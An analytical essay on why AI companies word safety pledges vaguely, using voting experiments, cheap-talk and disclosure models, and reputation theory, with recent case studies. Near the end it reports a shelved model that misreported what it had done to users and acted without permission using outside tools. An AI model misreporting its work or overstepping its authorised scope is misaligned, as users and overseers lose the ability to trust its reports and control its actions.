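Some later models explain ambiguity without assuming that voters like risk. In Alesina and Holden's model, candidates stay vague to balance their appeal to the median voter against their appeal to campaign contributors, much as a company might need to appeal to both recruits and investors. Vagueness also leaves them some freedom to change position between a primary and a general election. In *Ambiguity in election games*, a vague candidate can let voters with different preferences each hope to get their favorite policy. Jensen (2007), in *Projection Effects and Strategic Ambiguity in Electoral Competition*, starts from psychological theories in which voters' liking for a candidate affects where they think the candidate stands.

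It is hard to tell from election results whether vagueness wins votes, because politicians tend to be vague with audiences who won't mind. Tomz and Van Houweling avoided this problem with a survey experiment on 1,001 American adults in August 2007. Respondents placed themselves on a seven-point scale, from a large increase in government services to a large decrease, and then chose between pairs of candidates. In each pair, one candidate took an exact position and the other took a position covering three of the seven points, for example by favoring an increase without saying how large. Half the respondents saw candidates identified only by letters, and half saw a Democrat and a Republican. Many respondents later saw a matching pair with a precise candidate at the middle of the vague candidate's range, which showed whether the vagueness itself had changed their choice.

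On average, vagueness did not hurt candidates. It raised their vote share by 0.8 percentage points without party labels, which could easily be chance, and by 2.1 points with them. Among members of the candidate's own party, the gain was 5.3 points, rising to about 10 when the two candidates were roughly equally close to the respondent. Vagueness had no net effect on members of the other party. But the 5.3-point gain comes from few people. When both candidates were precise, 14 of 114 respondents chose the other party's candidate. When their own party's candidate was vague, seven of those 14 switched to that candidate, and one of the other 100 switched away.

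Loyal voters seem to have given their candidate the benefit of the doubt. When respondents guessed where a vague candidate from their own party stood, they placed the candidate 0.32 scale points closer to their own position than the middle of the range was. They did not do this for candidates identified only by letters, and they did not place the other party's candidates significantly farther away.

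Other results are less favorable to vague politicians. In contests without party labels where the precise candidate stood exactly in the middle of the vague candidate's range, only 32% of respondents chose the vague one. Simas's *Medicare for All, Some, or None?* tested a real case, Kamala Harris's unclear position on health care before the 2020 election. The vagueness gave Harris little or no advantage over two leading Democratic rivals, and it hurt her against Elizabeth Warren among some respondents.

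People who admire a company are probably optimistic in the same way as loyal voters. An engineer who already admires an AI company may read "We will launch responsibly" as a promise to delay, while an equally admiring investor reads it as a promise to launch on time. In the payoff table, the engineer might put *p* at 0.8 and the investor at 0.2. Both are now confident and one of them is wrong, so the company benefits from a misunderstanding that did not exist when both saw even odds. It could also keep both audiences in cases where less optimistic readers in one of them would have left.

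Other findings carry over less well. Someone changing jobs has far more at stake than a survey respondent choosing a candidate, and can ask questions first. Safety-minded recruits are also likely to have firm views. Where candidates had no party labels, respondents who were extremely sure of their own position were about 9 points less likely to choose the vague candidate, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. The experiment also recorded only first reactions to mild vagueness on a familiar issue, and Tomz and Van Houweling warn against extrapolating to other kinds of vagueness.

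### Innocent reasons for loose wording

Companies often have reasons for vagueness other than pleasing two audiences, such as real uncertainty about future technology. A company writing a testing policy in 2023 could not know which tests a model in 2026 would need. *Ambiguity and Representation*, by Kartik, Van Weelden and Wolton, models politicians who learn important facts only after taking office, and whose vague platforms let them adapt. Voters have to weigh this adaptability against the risk that politicians will use their freedom to pursue their own preferences. The best arrangement usually gives politicians some freedom, but full discretion only if they have no bias. By the same reasoning, a company under commercial pressure to launch should get some, but not unlimited, room to adapt its safety tests.

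An organization may also keep a statement vague because its own people disagree. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010), in *Strategic ambiguity as a rhetorical resource for enabling multiple interests*, followed a British business school for three years as it pursued "internationalization", which different groups understood according to their own interests. Power in such organizations is spread among professionals and managers, so nobody can impose one meaning. An AI company with influential researchers may have the same difficulty, and a vague sentence may be the only one its leaders can agree on.

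Staff also speak informally. An executive answering a question on stage, or a researcher talking to friends over dinner, has not defined every term or checked the answer with colleagues. Two listeners can form different ideas of what the company intends. This may be one reason people got different impressions from Anthropic about whether it would advance the frontier.

Precise rules are also hard to write in advance. Suppose a company promises never to release a model without thirty days of outside testing, and then finds a dangerous flaw in a model that millions of people are using. It has a repaired version ready, but under the rule it must either leave the flawed model running for a month or shut down the service. The drafters could have made an exception for repairs, but then they would have had to define "repair" narrowly enough that the company could not pass off a new model as one.

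### One sentence, several motives

Four people at a hypothetical AI company could approve the statement "We will launch responsibly" for different reasons. The head of safety wants a firmer pledge but accepts this one as the best she can get. An engineer likes the wording because nobody knows yet which tests will matter. The lawyer wants nothing that a court could enforce, and the head of fundraising expects investors to hear that the launch is on schedule. Because all four approve the same wording, readers cannot tell from it which motive prevailed.

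*Shaping Strategic Action Through the Rhetorical Construction and Exploitation of Ambiguity* (Sillince, Jarzabkowski and Shaw, 2012) reports a similar mixture at a business school, where people appealed to common values both to protect particular interests and to invite others to take part. Research on strategic ambiguity seldom establishes managers' motives. Cappellaro and colleagues urge scholars to investigate those motives directly rather than assume them, and to ask whether managers know their messages are ambiguous.

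Motives can also change after publication. Eisenberg acknowledged that people may create ambiguity by accident and exploit it later, as Alder's executives did when they rejected the footnote.

The innocent reasons explain why a company leaves a question open, but they rarely explain why it would hide that the question is open. An uncertain company can write, "We have not decided whether a failed test will delay the launch." It might have an innocent reason to avoid even that sentence, since the admission may restart an argument among the staff. But theawareness that the question is open would lose it support only from people who had mistaken its statement for a promise, because the recruits and investors in the payoff table already know that they are gambling.

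## What a costless pledge can and cannot convey

If a pledge is cheap talk, meaning that it costs the company nothing, whether recruits and investors should ignore it depends on how far the company's interests differ from theirs. A company whose interests match theirs completely has no reason to mislead them. But if all companies want as much trust as they can get, they will all claim to be careful, and nobody will learn anything from the claim. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the similar example of job applicants, who would all claim to be good employees.

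### A company that wants slightly too much trust

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled the cases in between. A sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. When their interests differ somewhat, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found and fixed mistakes in the original proof, but the theorem itself was correct.

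Suppose an AI company's caution is a number between 0 (it would launch a model whatever the tests showed) and 1 (it would delay for any failed test). The company knows this number, but outsiders think every value is equally likely. Outsiders want their trust to match the company's caution, because a recruit who trusts too much joins a company that will disappoint her, and one who trusts too little turns down a good job. The company wants their trust to be 0.1 higher than its caution, but not much higher, because staff who expected far more caution than they got might resign in public. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the trust it wants and the trust that results.

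Exact reports cannot be credible here. If outsiders believed whatever number the company named, a company at 0.5 would name 0.6. If outsiders expected this and subtracted 0.1, the company would name 0.7, and so on.

Two rough statements can work. Say that companies below some cutoff *c* announce "We test our models", and companies above it announce "Safety comes before any launch date". After the modest statement, outsiders know only that the company lies between 0 and *c*, so they set their trust in the middle, at *c*/2. After the strong statement they set it at (1 + *c*)/2. A company exactly at the cutoff must like both results equally, so the trust it wants has to lie halfway between them:

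*c* + 0.1 = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = (1 + 2*c*)/4

This gives *c* = 0.3, and trust levels of 0.15 and 0.65.

| Company's caution | Trust it wants | Statement it makes | Trust it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | Modest | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | Modest | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | Either | 0.15 or 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | Strong | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | Strong | 0.65 |

No company here would gain by switching. The company at 0.2 wants more trust than the 0.15 it gets, but 0.65 is further above the level it wants than 0.15 is below it.

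If the company's bias is *b* instead of 0.1, the cutoff is ½ − 2*b*. It drops as the bias grows and reaches zero when the bias is 0.25. At that level or above, even the least cautious companies prefer the strong statement, so outsiders learn nothing from it and leave their trust at 0.5.

A smaller bias allows more statements. The same halfway condition makes each range 4*b* longer than the one below it. With a bias of 0.1, a third range would have to be longer than 0.8 and the second longer than 0.4, which together exceed the scale's length of 1. With a bias of 0.05, three ranges fit. The strongest statement always covers the widest range of companies, so it is also the vaguest.

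In general, according to lecture slides from Columbia University, there is a largest workable number of ranges, and every smaller number, down to one, also works. With only one range, audiences ignore all pledges, so companies have no reason to choose their words carefully.

In this example, outsiders who hear the strong statement correctly conclude that the company's level of caution is somewhere between 0.3 and 1. But they trust a company at 0.4 too much and a company at 0.9 too little, by 0.25 in each case. Their trust averages 0.5 across all companies, which is also the average level of caution, so the companies as a group get none of the extra trust they want. The most cautious companies do worst, because less cautious companies would also say anything they could say.

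Vague wording alone is therefore poor evidence of deception. To the extent that signing the White House pledges put no burden on companies, a rational reader could learn from a signature at most that the company was above some low cutoff. If a company could commit to reporting its exact number, its expected loss would fall from about 0.041 to 0.01. It cannot make that commitment with words alone in a single encounter, though repeated dealings may help.

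### Audiences that discount too little

A company can benefit from a misunderstanding only if some people trust its statements too much. They may believe whatever they hear, or they may underestimate how badly the company wants their trust.

Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, studied a receiver who might naively believe the message. They found that the sender inflates the language and the receiver's response is biased, but the messages carry more precise information than they would if all receivers were strategic. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) also found that senders inflate their language and deceive naive receivers.

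Suppose, for example, that half the audience is credulous, that the scale has no upper end, and that the company still wants to be trusted 0.1 more than its caution warrants. In one stable outcome, every company overstates its caution by 0.2. A company whose true level of caution is 0.5 claims 0.7. Credulous hearers believe the claim, while skeptics subtract 0.2 and arrive at 0.5. The company wants everyone to believe 0.6, but it has no reason to change its claim, because a slightly higher one would move skeptics closer to 0.6 and move credulous hearers further above it by the same amount.

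In this version, the overstatement equals the company's bias divided by the credulous share of the audience. If only one listener in five is credulous, companies overstate by 0.5 instead of 0.2. Even if hardly anyone takes these pledges literally, the few who do could be badly wrong about the company.

Outsiders who discount a company's statements can still misplace their trust if they misjudge its motives. In the two-statement example, suppose outsiders believe the bias is 0.1 when it is really 0.3, perhaps because they do not know the company is about to raise money. They still respond to the weak statement with trust of 0.15 and to the strong one with trust of 0.65. But every company with caution above 0.1 now prefers the strong statement. The average caution of those companies is 0.55, so outsiders trust them 0.10 too much on average. If outsiders had known the real bias, they would have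 ignored both statements.

Readers can easily misjudge how much to discount an old pledge. A company that wrote one as a small research group may want trust much more once it sells products to millions of people. Readers who still discount the pledge by the old amount will overestimate the company, even if the wording hasn't changed.

### Why people prefer vagueness to lying

So far, this section has assumed that a company can make false statements without consequence. Other models assume that senders can stay silent but cannot lie, because receivers can verify anything they say. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) covers the case in between, where senders can lie but bear a cost for it. A company that lies might face a lawsuit, or objections from employees who know the truth. Senders in Kartik's model still exaggerate, by an amount that depends on the cost of lying,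 and those near the top of the scale bunch on the strongest messages because no stronger ones are available.

If lying has a downside and vagueness does not, a company with something to hide has a good reason to be vague. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010), in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, tested this at Tilburg University with pairs of players who could each contribute to a joint project. The project's value was low, middling or high, and only one player, the leader, knew which. At the middling value, each player earned 90 points if both contributed and 40 if neither did, but a player who held back while the other contributed earned 100. A leader who wanted the other player, the follower, to contribute therefore had a reason to hide that the value was only middling.

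The leader chose first, and the follower saw that choice before choosing. Each of three versions of the game had 32 participants, who played 21 rounds with changing partners. In one version, leaders could send no message. In another, they had to name a single value, truthfully or not. In the third, they could also name several values or send a blank message.

When leaders had to name one value and the true value was middling, they lied in more than 70% of cases. Most often, in 43% of cases, they contributed and claimed that the value was high. That figure fell to 18% when vague messages were available. Leaders then sent a blank message in 18% of these cases and "middling or high" in another 12%.

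A vague message should have told followers that the value was probably not high, because leaders who knew it was high usually said so. Leaders who contributed sent "middling or high" 15 times in the whole experiment, and the value was high in only two of those rounds. Followers still contributed in 71% of them, not significantly less often than the 87% after a plain claim that the value was high.

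This is better evidence about speakers than about hearers. In the third version, followers also contributed 74% of the time after a leader who contributed had openly said that the value was middling, compared with 33% when all messages had to be precise. They may have stopped paying attention to messages once there were more of them. Vagueness also did not harm the pairs overall. They earned about 87% of the maximum possible, the same as pairs who could not communicate.

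### Silence as a message

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines lying and deception separately. Whether a message is a lie depends on its accepted meaning, whether it deceives depends on how the audience interprets it, and whether it does damage depends on the consequences. A company at 0.5 that claims to be at 0.7 lies to its whole audience but deceives only the credulous half.

According to the published version of *Lying and deception in games*, a sender deceives by choosing a message that leaves the audience's beliefs farther from the truth than another available message would have. Whether a statement is deceptive can therefore depend on how we measure that distance. A company with caution of 0.35 makes the strong statement and gets trust of 0.65, which is 0.30 too high. The modest statement would have got it trust of 0.15, which is 0.20 too low, so the company has deceived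 its audience if we measure by the level of trust. But the modest statement would have led outsiders to rule out 0.35, so the strong statement was more accurate if we measure by the probability they give to the truth. Sobel acknowledges that there are different ways to formalize inaccurate beliefs.

Silence can meet this definition if the sender can choose to stay silent, as in models of disclosure. Alder deceived candidates by this definition too, because its executives could have published the footnote about their partners' early access, which would have brought candidates closer to the truth than silence did.

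Birch is harder to classify because it did not know that candidates were misreading its pledge. Its silence left them with a false belief that a footnote would have corrected, but Birch expected them to understand the pledge without one. The classification depends on whether the analyst uses the candidates' actual beliefs or the beliefs Birch expected them to have. Game theorists can often avoid this choice because they usually assume that players correctly predict how others will interpret a message.

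### When silence is bad news

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each gave a reason why a company that can prove the truth should not gain from staying silent. Suppose an outside auditor scores each company's safety tests from 0 to 5, with every score equally likely. A company can publish its score or keep quiet, but it cannot fake one. If every company kept quiet, outsiders would guess 2.5, so a company with a 5 would do better to publish. The remaining companies would average 2, which gives a company with a 4 a reason to publish as well. This continues down the scale until outsiders can assume that a silent company scored 0. The argument holds only if outsiders read incomplete disclosure with skepticism, as Hagenbach and Saucet note in their work on motivated skepticism.

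It also requires facts that a company can prove, such as test results or a list of the partners who already have a model. A promise about next year's conduct doesn't qualify, because nobody can verify it yet.

The accounting scholar Ronald Dye explained in 1985 why a company can still benefit from silence when outsiders cannot tell whether it has anything to disclose. For example, suppose six of twelve companies have never had an audit, cannot prove that they haven't, and would average 2.5 if they had one. The other six have audit scores of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the companies with 0 and 1 stay silent along with the unaudited six, the silent group averages 2. Outsiders who guess 2 for each silent company are right on average, and the two low scorers are better off than if they had published. Companies with a 3 or more still publish, while the company with a 2 does equally well either way.

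A company that knows people are misreading its pledge can hide in a similar way among companies that do not know. Suppose 100 companies have given Alder's pledge, and half of them make their partners wait for the outside tests, as candidates assume. If all 100 knew what candidates assumed, those 50 would confirm it, and candidates could conclude that any company that stayed silent does not make its partners wait.

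If only 40% of each group know, then 20 of the companies that make partners wait confirm it, and 30 say nothing because they do not realize there is anything to confirm. The other 50 companies all say nothing, 20 of them on purpose. So 30 of the 80 silent companies, or about 38%, make their partners wait. If 90% of each group knew, that share would fall to 5 in 55, or about 9%.

Outsiders therefore learn more from silence when they can be confident that the company knows about the misreading, for example because a candidate has written to ask about it.

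### How people read silence and vague claims

In experiments, many people are too trusting even when they know that the other side has something to gain. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. They withheld more when they expected receivers to be more trusting, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough about what senders had withheld.

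*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) used a similar game to compare silence with vagueness. Each of its 158 participants in Munich was assigned to be a sender or a receiver for 15 rounds. In each round, the sender saw a number from 0 to 5 and the receiver tried to guess it. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. In the precise version, senders could reveal the exact number or say nothing. In the flexible version, they could also give any range that contained the number. Senders could not lie in either version.

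A sender whose number is 2 can truthfully say it is "between 2 and 5". A receiver who takes this at face value guesses the middle, 3.5. A skeptical receiver reasons that a sender with a higher number would have said "between 3 and 5", and so guesses 2. Deversi and colleagues compare the sender to a college that ranks tenth and calls itself a top-ten college.

Most senders in the flexible version used the trick, typically by naming a range from their own number up to 5. After vague messages or silence, the true number was on average 13% of the way up the possible range, but receivers guessed 25%. In the precise version, senders with a 0 or 1 almost always kept quiet, and those with a 3 or more revealed their number over 80% of the time. When senders kept quiet, receivers guessed about 1.65 on average, but the true number averaged about 1.25.

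The guesses clustered around the skeptical answer and the naive one, though it is less clear how many people were naive. Deversi and colleagues describe 57% of receivers as sophisticated, but the shares they give for the two versions (52.5% and 61.5% naive) imply that 57% were naive. It is safe to say that roughly half were naive.

Naive receivers made smaller mistakes when senders had to be precise. Across all receivers the improvement was not statistically significant, partly because a few senders in the precise version failed to reveal a 5, so receivers' guesses were far off. The improvement became significant when the researchers counted only the 70% of rounds in which senders behaved as the theory predicted. In those rounds receivers guessed 3.40 on average in the flexible version and 2.87 in the precise one, so senders who used vagueness as predicted benefited considerably. Some institutions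 already limit this kind of vagueness. The German product tester Stiftung Warentest, for example, does not let companies advertise a grade such as "very good" without the exact mark.

Readers can apply the skeptics' rule to AI pledges. If a company says outside experts get "at least a week" with each model, the best guess is a week, because a company that gave them a month would probably say so. The rule is less reliable outside laboratory experiments, because a company that usually gives more time may write "at least a week" only to leave room for an urgent repair.

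Receivers in Munich became more skeptical over the 15 rounds because they learned the true number after each one. People who rely on AI companies' pledges seldom get such quick or clear feedback. A recruit changes jobs a few times and may never find out when the partners got the model, so she is probably more like the receivers in the early rounds.

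## How reputation and costly acts make a pledge believable

When people deal with companies only once, pledges that require no sacrifice can at best help them sort the companies into rough groups. But AI companies deal with the same recruits, investors and regulators for years, and have something to lose if those people stop trusting them. That risk can make a pledge believable, provided people would notice if the company broke it.

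### When keeping a pledge pays

Suppose a company has pledged that outside experts will test its next model before release. A rival is about to launch, and skipping the tests would bring the company a one-time gain of 10. Public trust is worth 2 a year to the company, which discounts future benefits by a factor of 0.9 per year. This factor reflects both impatience and the chance that the company will not be around to benefit. The numbers in this section's examples are illustrative.

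Trust from next year onward is worth

2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 2 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 18.

A company that keeps its pledge keeps all 18. A company that breaks it gets the 10, but with probability *q* the audience recognizes the breach and never trusts the company again. Breaking the pledge is therefore worth 10 + (1 − *q*) × 18 on average, and the company does at least as well by keeping it if

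10 ≤ *q* × 18.

In general, a company keeps its pledge when the one-time gain from breaking it is at most *q* times the discounted value of future trust. For the company to keep its pledge here, *q* must be at least 0.56.

| Pledge | *q* | Expected loss from breaking it | Gain from breaking it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Outside experts will have the model for thirty days before anyone else outside the company does." | 0.9 | 16.2 | 10 | Kept |
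| "We will test the model thoroughly before release." | 0.4 | 7.2 | 10 | Broken |

The same company faces the same temptation in both rows, and only the wording differs.

Clear wording isn't enough if outsiders cannot see what the company does. Suppose they have only a 50% chance of finding out that it skipped the tests. Then *q* cannot be above 0.5, the expected loss is at most 9, and the company breaks its pledge even if the wording is perfectly clear.

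False alarms also weaken the incentive to keep a pledge. If people recognize a real breach 60% of the time but also see a breach 10% of the time when there was none, a company that keeps its pledge still risks its reputation. Keeping the pledge lowers the chance of being blamed by only 50 percentage points, and 0.5 × 18 = 9 is again too little to deter a breach.

The result depends on how much the company values the future. With a discount factor of 0.8, future trust is worth only 8, so the company takes the 10 even if everyone is certain to notice. Leaders who think the next two years will decide the AI race may reason this way. Forgiveness has a similar effect. If trust returned after three years, the company would lose only about 4.9 from a recognized breach.

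### What a good record proves

In 1982 the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed how a party can profit from a reputation for being something it is not. They used a puzzle about a chain store with branches in, say, twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a shop. A price war would cost the chain more than sharing the market, so in the last town it would share. The rival in the nineteenth town can work this out and expects the chain to share there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival opens a shop and the chain never fights.

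Kreps and Wilson changed one assumption by letting rivals slightly suspect that the chain enjoys price wars. Even a chain that doesn't enjoy them would then fight in the early towns to keep the suspicion alive. Rivals expect this and stay out until the last few towns.

An AI company that doesn't care about safety could keep its early pledges so that outsiders still think it might care. While it keeps them, it behaves exactly like a sincere company, so its record doesn't show whether it is sincere.

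In Joel Sobel's 1985 model of credibility, an adviser may be a friend or an enemy, and the person taking the advice does not know which. An enemy builds a good reputation by giving accurate advice while little is at stake, then lies when the stakes are high enough to be worth losing all future credibility.

Keeping one very expensive pledge is better evidence of a company's sincerity than keeping any number of pledges that cost almost nothing, because an insincere company would keep the cheap ones too. Suppose outsiders think a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If it keeps ten cheap pledges, the odds stay even. If it then keeps a very expensive pledge that a sincere company would always keep and an insincere one would keep only one time in five, the probability that it is sincere rises to 83%.

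Reputations are also harder to maintain when outsiders see conduct imperfectly. Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved in 2004 that, under fairly general conditions, a false reputation of this kind cannot last forever. Suppose testers complain about one launch in ten when a company gives them enough time, and about three in ten when it cuts corners. A trusted company can cut corners occasionally because people attribute a single complaint to bad luck. But if people became so trusting that complaints no longer worried them, the company would have no reason to behave well and would cut corners often enough for a pattern to appear. Over forty launches, people would expect about four complaints from an honest company but see closer to twelve.

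That theorem is about the long run, and few AI companies launch forty models under the same pledge. If a company rewrites its testing policy every year, outsiders have to start counting again under each new version, and may never see enough launches to tell whether the company was unlucky or wasn't trying to keep its pledge. Vague wording delays them further, because they cannot agree on which complaints are valid.

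### When one company's breach hurts its rivals

People who cannot observe each company closely may judge it partly by how other companies behave. In Jean Tirole's 1996 model of collective reputations, people know each group member's record only imperfectly, and newcomers can suffer for misconduct that happened before they joined. Because people distrust them whatever they do, newcomers have less reason to behave well, and the group's bad reputation can outlast everyone who caused it.

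The pledge-keeping condition shows how this might happen among AI companies. Suppose one company openly breaks a safety pledge, and recruits become more cynical about all of them. Trust in a rival is then worth 1 a year instead of 2, which lowers the value of its future trust from 18 to 9. Even with clear wording and a *q* of 0.9, the rival now expects to lose only 8.1 by breaking its own pledge, so it breaks the pledge to gain 10, although only people's expectations of it have changed. The first company got the whole benefit of its breach but bore only part of the damage.

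This worry differs from the one about companies using Anthropic's policy changes as an excuse, because it doesn't depend on rivals wanting to follow anyone's example. The effect could also go the other way if people who leave one company in disgust look for a more trustworthy one, but that depends on whether they can tell the companies apart. Grading each company separately helps them do so. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked it first in five of six areas, so readers of its index have less reason to judge Anthropic by its competitors.

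### Tying hands and sinking costs

Companies can also act in ways that make their pledges more believable. The economist Thomas Schelling worked on a version of this problem in the 1950s, when the United States wanted other countries to believe it would go to war to defend distant interests. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) describes his solution, which was for states to tie their own hands by making it impossible or very damaging to back down.

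Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished tying hands from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by doing something that will hurt them later if they don't follow through, such as making a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning. They sink costs by spending up front, such as by mobilizing troops. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, writes that the distinction cleared up a long-standing confusion between commitment, which changes what a state will later want to do, and signaling, which reveals what it already wants.

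Tying hands increases what an AI company loses by breaking a pledge. Suppose the company signs a contract under which it pays a penalty of 5 if it skips the outside tests. Its loss from a recognized breach is now 23, but it bears that loss only if somebody can establish that it broke the pledge. With the vague wording, the expected loss is 0.4 × 23, or 9.2, and the company still breaks the pledge. It would keep the vague pledge only if the penalty were at least 7, whereas it would keep the clear pledge without any penalty.

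Money that a company has already spent can only reveal what kind of company it is, not change its later choices in this way. Suppose a monitoring system costs 4, and being thought sincere is worth 3. A sincere company also values the system itself at 3, so its net cost is 1 and it buys the system. An insincere company has no use for the system and would be paying 4 to gain 3, so it doesn't buy. The purchase is a costly signal because its net cost is lower for the sincere company. If both companies valued the system equally, buying it would reveal nothing, however much it cost.

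*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown University's policy research center CSET, applies these ideas to AI. It classifies public commitments to test models as tying hands, and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. It adds two categories, installment costs and reducible costs. A company incurs installment costs over time, for example by continuing to verify its systems. It incurs reducible costs up front but may earn them back, for example by funding research into models whose workings people can interpret.

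In a case study on the release of language models, CSET found that the system card OpenAI published for GPT-4 was a weaker signal of commitment to safety than it could have been, because the rush that followed ChatGPT's earlier launch overshadowed it. CSET viewed Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude more favorably. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

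Calling a public commitment a costly signal is a little generous, though. The commitment constrains a company only if people would notice a breach and penalize the company for it, which again depends on *q*.

### What companies' acts reveal

In its frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI pledges not to deploy models with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject. Outsiders would find it hard to show that the company had broken this pledge.

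OpenAI did act on the framework in August 2026. It slowed development of its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, until it had the right safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level of cyber capability (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI released the model less than four weeks later, on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organizations.

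OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes some of what the company gave up. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring systems used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity they monitored. These would be substantial costs, and the monitoring is an installment cost, which continues for as long as the company keeps monitoring. But outsiders know about these costs mainly because OpenAI announced them, and announcing a cost that nobody else can verify is closer to cheap talk.

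Anthropic had made a larger sacrifice in April. It judged that Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, was too good at cyberattacks to release broadly. According to *The Deferral Trap*, the company published a 244-page system card for the model and gave access only to selected technology partners, so that defenders could prepare before others built a similar model.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reports in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier models at completing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools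 when that might be unsafe.

The table sorts these acts from least to most revealing. The order is a judgment, and the last two rows are close.

| Act | How much it reveals | Why a company indifferent to safety might do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Pledging to "sufficiently minimize" risks | Little | It decides for itself what is sufficient |
| Slowing GPT-6 Astra | Some | The delay was short, and ignoring a published policy would have looked bad |
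| Paying for monitoring | Some, and more the longer it continues | Monitoring also protects the company from its own models |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | A fair amount | Customers would have disliked the model's faults |
| Holding back Claude Mythos Preview | The most | It might fear lawsuits or regulation, and its partners still got the model |

Mythos Preview comes last because, as far as outsiders can tell, it worked well, so Anthropic gave up sales of a product people wanted. The product that OpenAI gave up selling might have annoyed customers.

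### Rival explanations for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

A model that misreports its work and acts without permission is a bad product as well as a safety risk. OpenAI also had alternatives to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the announcement (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had advertised that model as better than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope, so a successor that was worse at this would have been awkward to sell.

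OpenAI may also have been short of computing power. Earlier that month it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because Astra was so heavily used, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Government pressure may have been another reason. In June the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). A company that expected more such requests might hold back a troublesome model to avoid another.

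Other explanations concern the timing of the news. Beaumont (2026) points out in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that it came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. It also came on the eve of OpenAI's developer conference, and the software developer Reece (2026) guessed in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* that OpenAI had arranged the story so that people would not expect the model there. He may be right, but this would explain why OpenAI talked about the decision when it did, not why it made the decision.

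Against all this, OpenAI lost a launch that was only days or weeks away, while, by Reece's account, Anthropic was attracting customers with a cheaper model. OpenAI also publicly admitted that it had built a more deceptive model. CDT (2025), a digital rights group commenting on California AI policy, observed that companies may see disclosing hazardous capabilities as a reputational risk. Much the same applies to disclosing bad behavior.

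The more often an insincere company would have made the same decision, the less the decision tells an observer about sincerity. Suppose the observer initially thinks the company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and a sincere company would shelve such a model 80% of the time. If an insincere company would do so only 10% of the time, the probability of sincerity rises to 89%. If the model's commercial drawbacks raise that 10% to 40%, the probability of sincerity is only 67%. The second figure seems more accurate, since customers would notice the model's faults.

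OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is weaker evidence about whether it keeps its pledges. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She gave reasons that compared it with the previous model. If OpenAI had published a bar in advance, outsiders could have seen that it was following a rule and could check whether it holds the next model to the same one. News reports also differ on what OpenAI decided. Beaumont calls it a delay, which would have been a smaller sacrifice, while Zeff writes that the company scrapped the release and will work on the safety of future models instead.

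### Why a sincere company might stay vague

Even if clear pledges are more believable, a sincere company may avoid them because of uncertainty, internal disagreement, or worry about breaches that do no harm. A company that promised testers thirty days and gave them twenty-nine has broken its word, and a hostile journalist could report this without mentioning that nothing went wrong. CSET also notes that transparency can conflict with security. A company might reasonably keep quiet about the exact tests a model must pass if the details would help attackers.

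Competition gives a company another reason to leave its own limits open until others accept them too, since it may lose ground to rivals if it commits alone. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal under which developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing agreed limits. The proposal leaves the first threshold open, which is understandable in an invitation to negotiate but also means that OpenAI has not yet bound itself to anything definite.

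These reasons matter less when being precise takes little effort. In the first example, an insincere company gains 10 by breaking the vague pledge and expects to lose 7.2, so the vague wording is worth 2.8 to it. A company that intends to keep its pledge doesn't get this benefit. If clearer wording would take only an afternoon to draft, most sincere companies should be willing to provide it.

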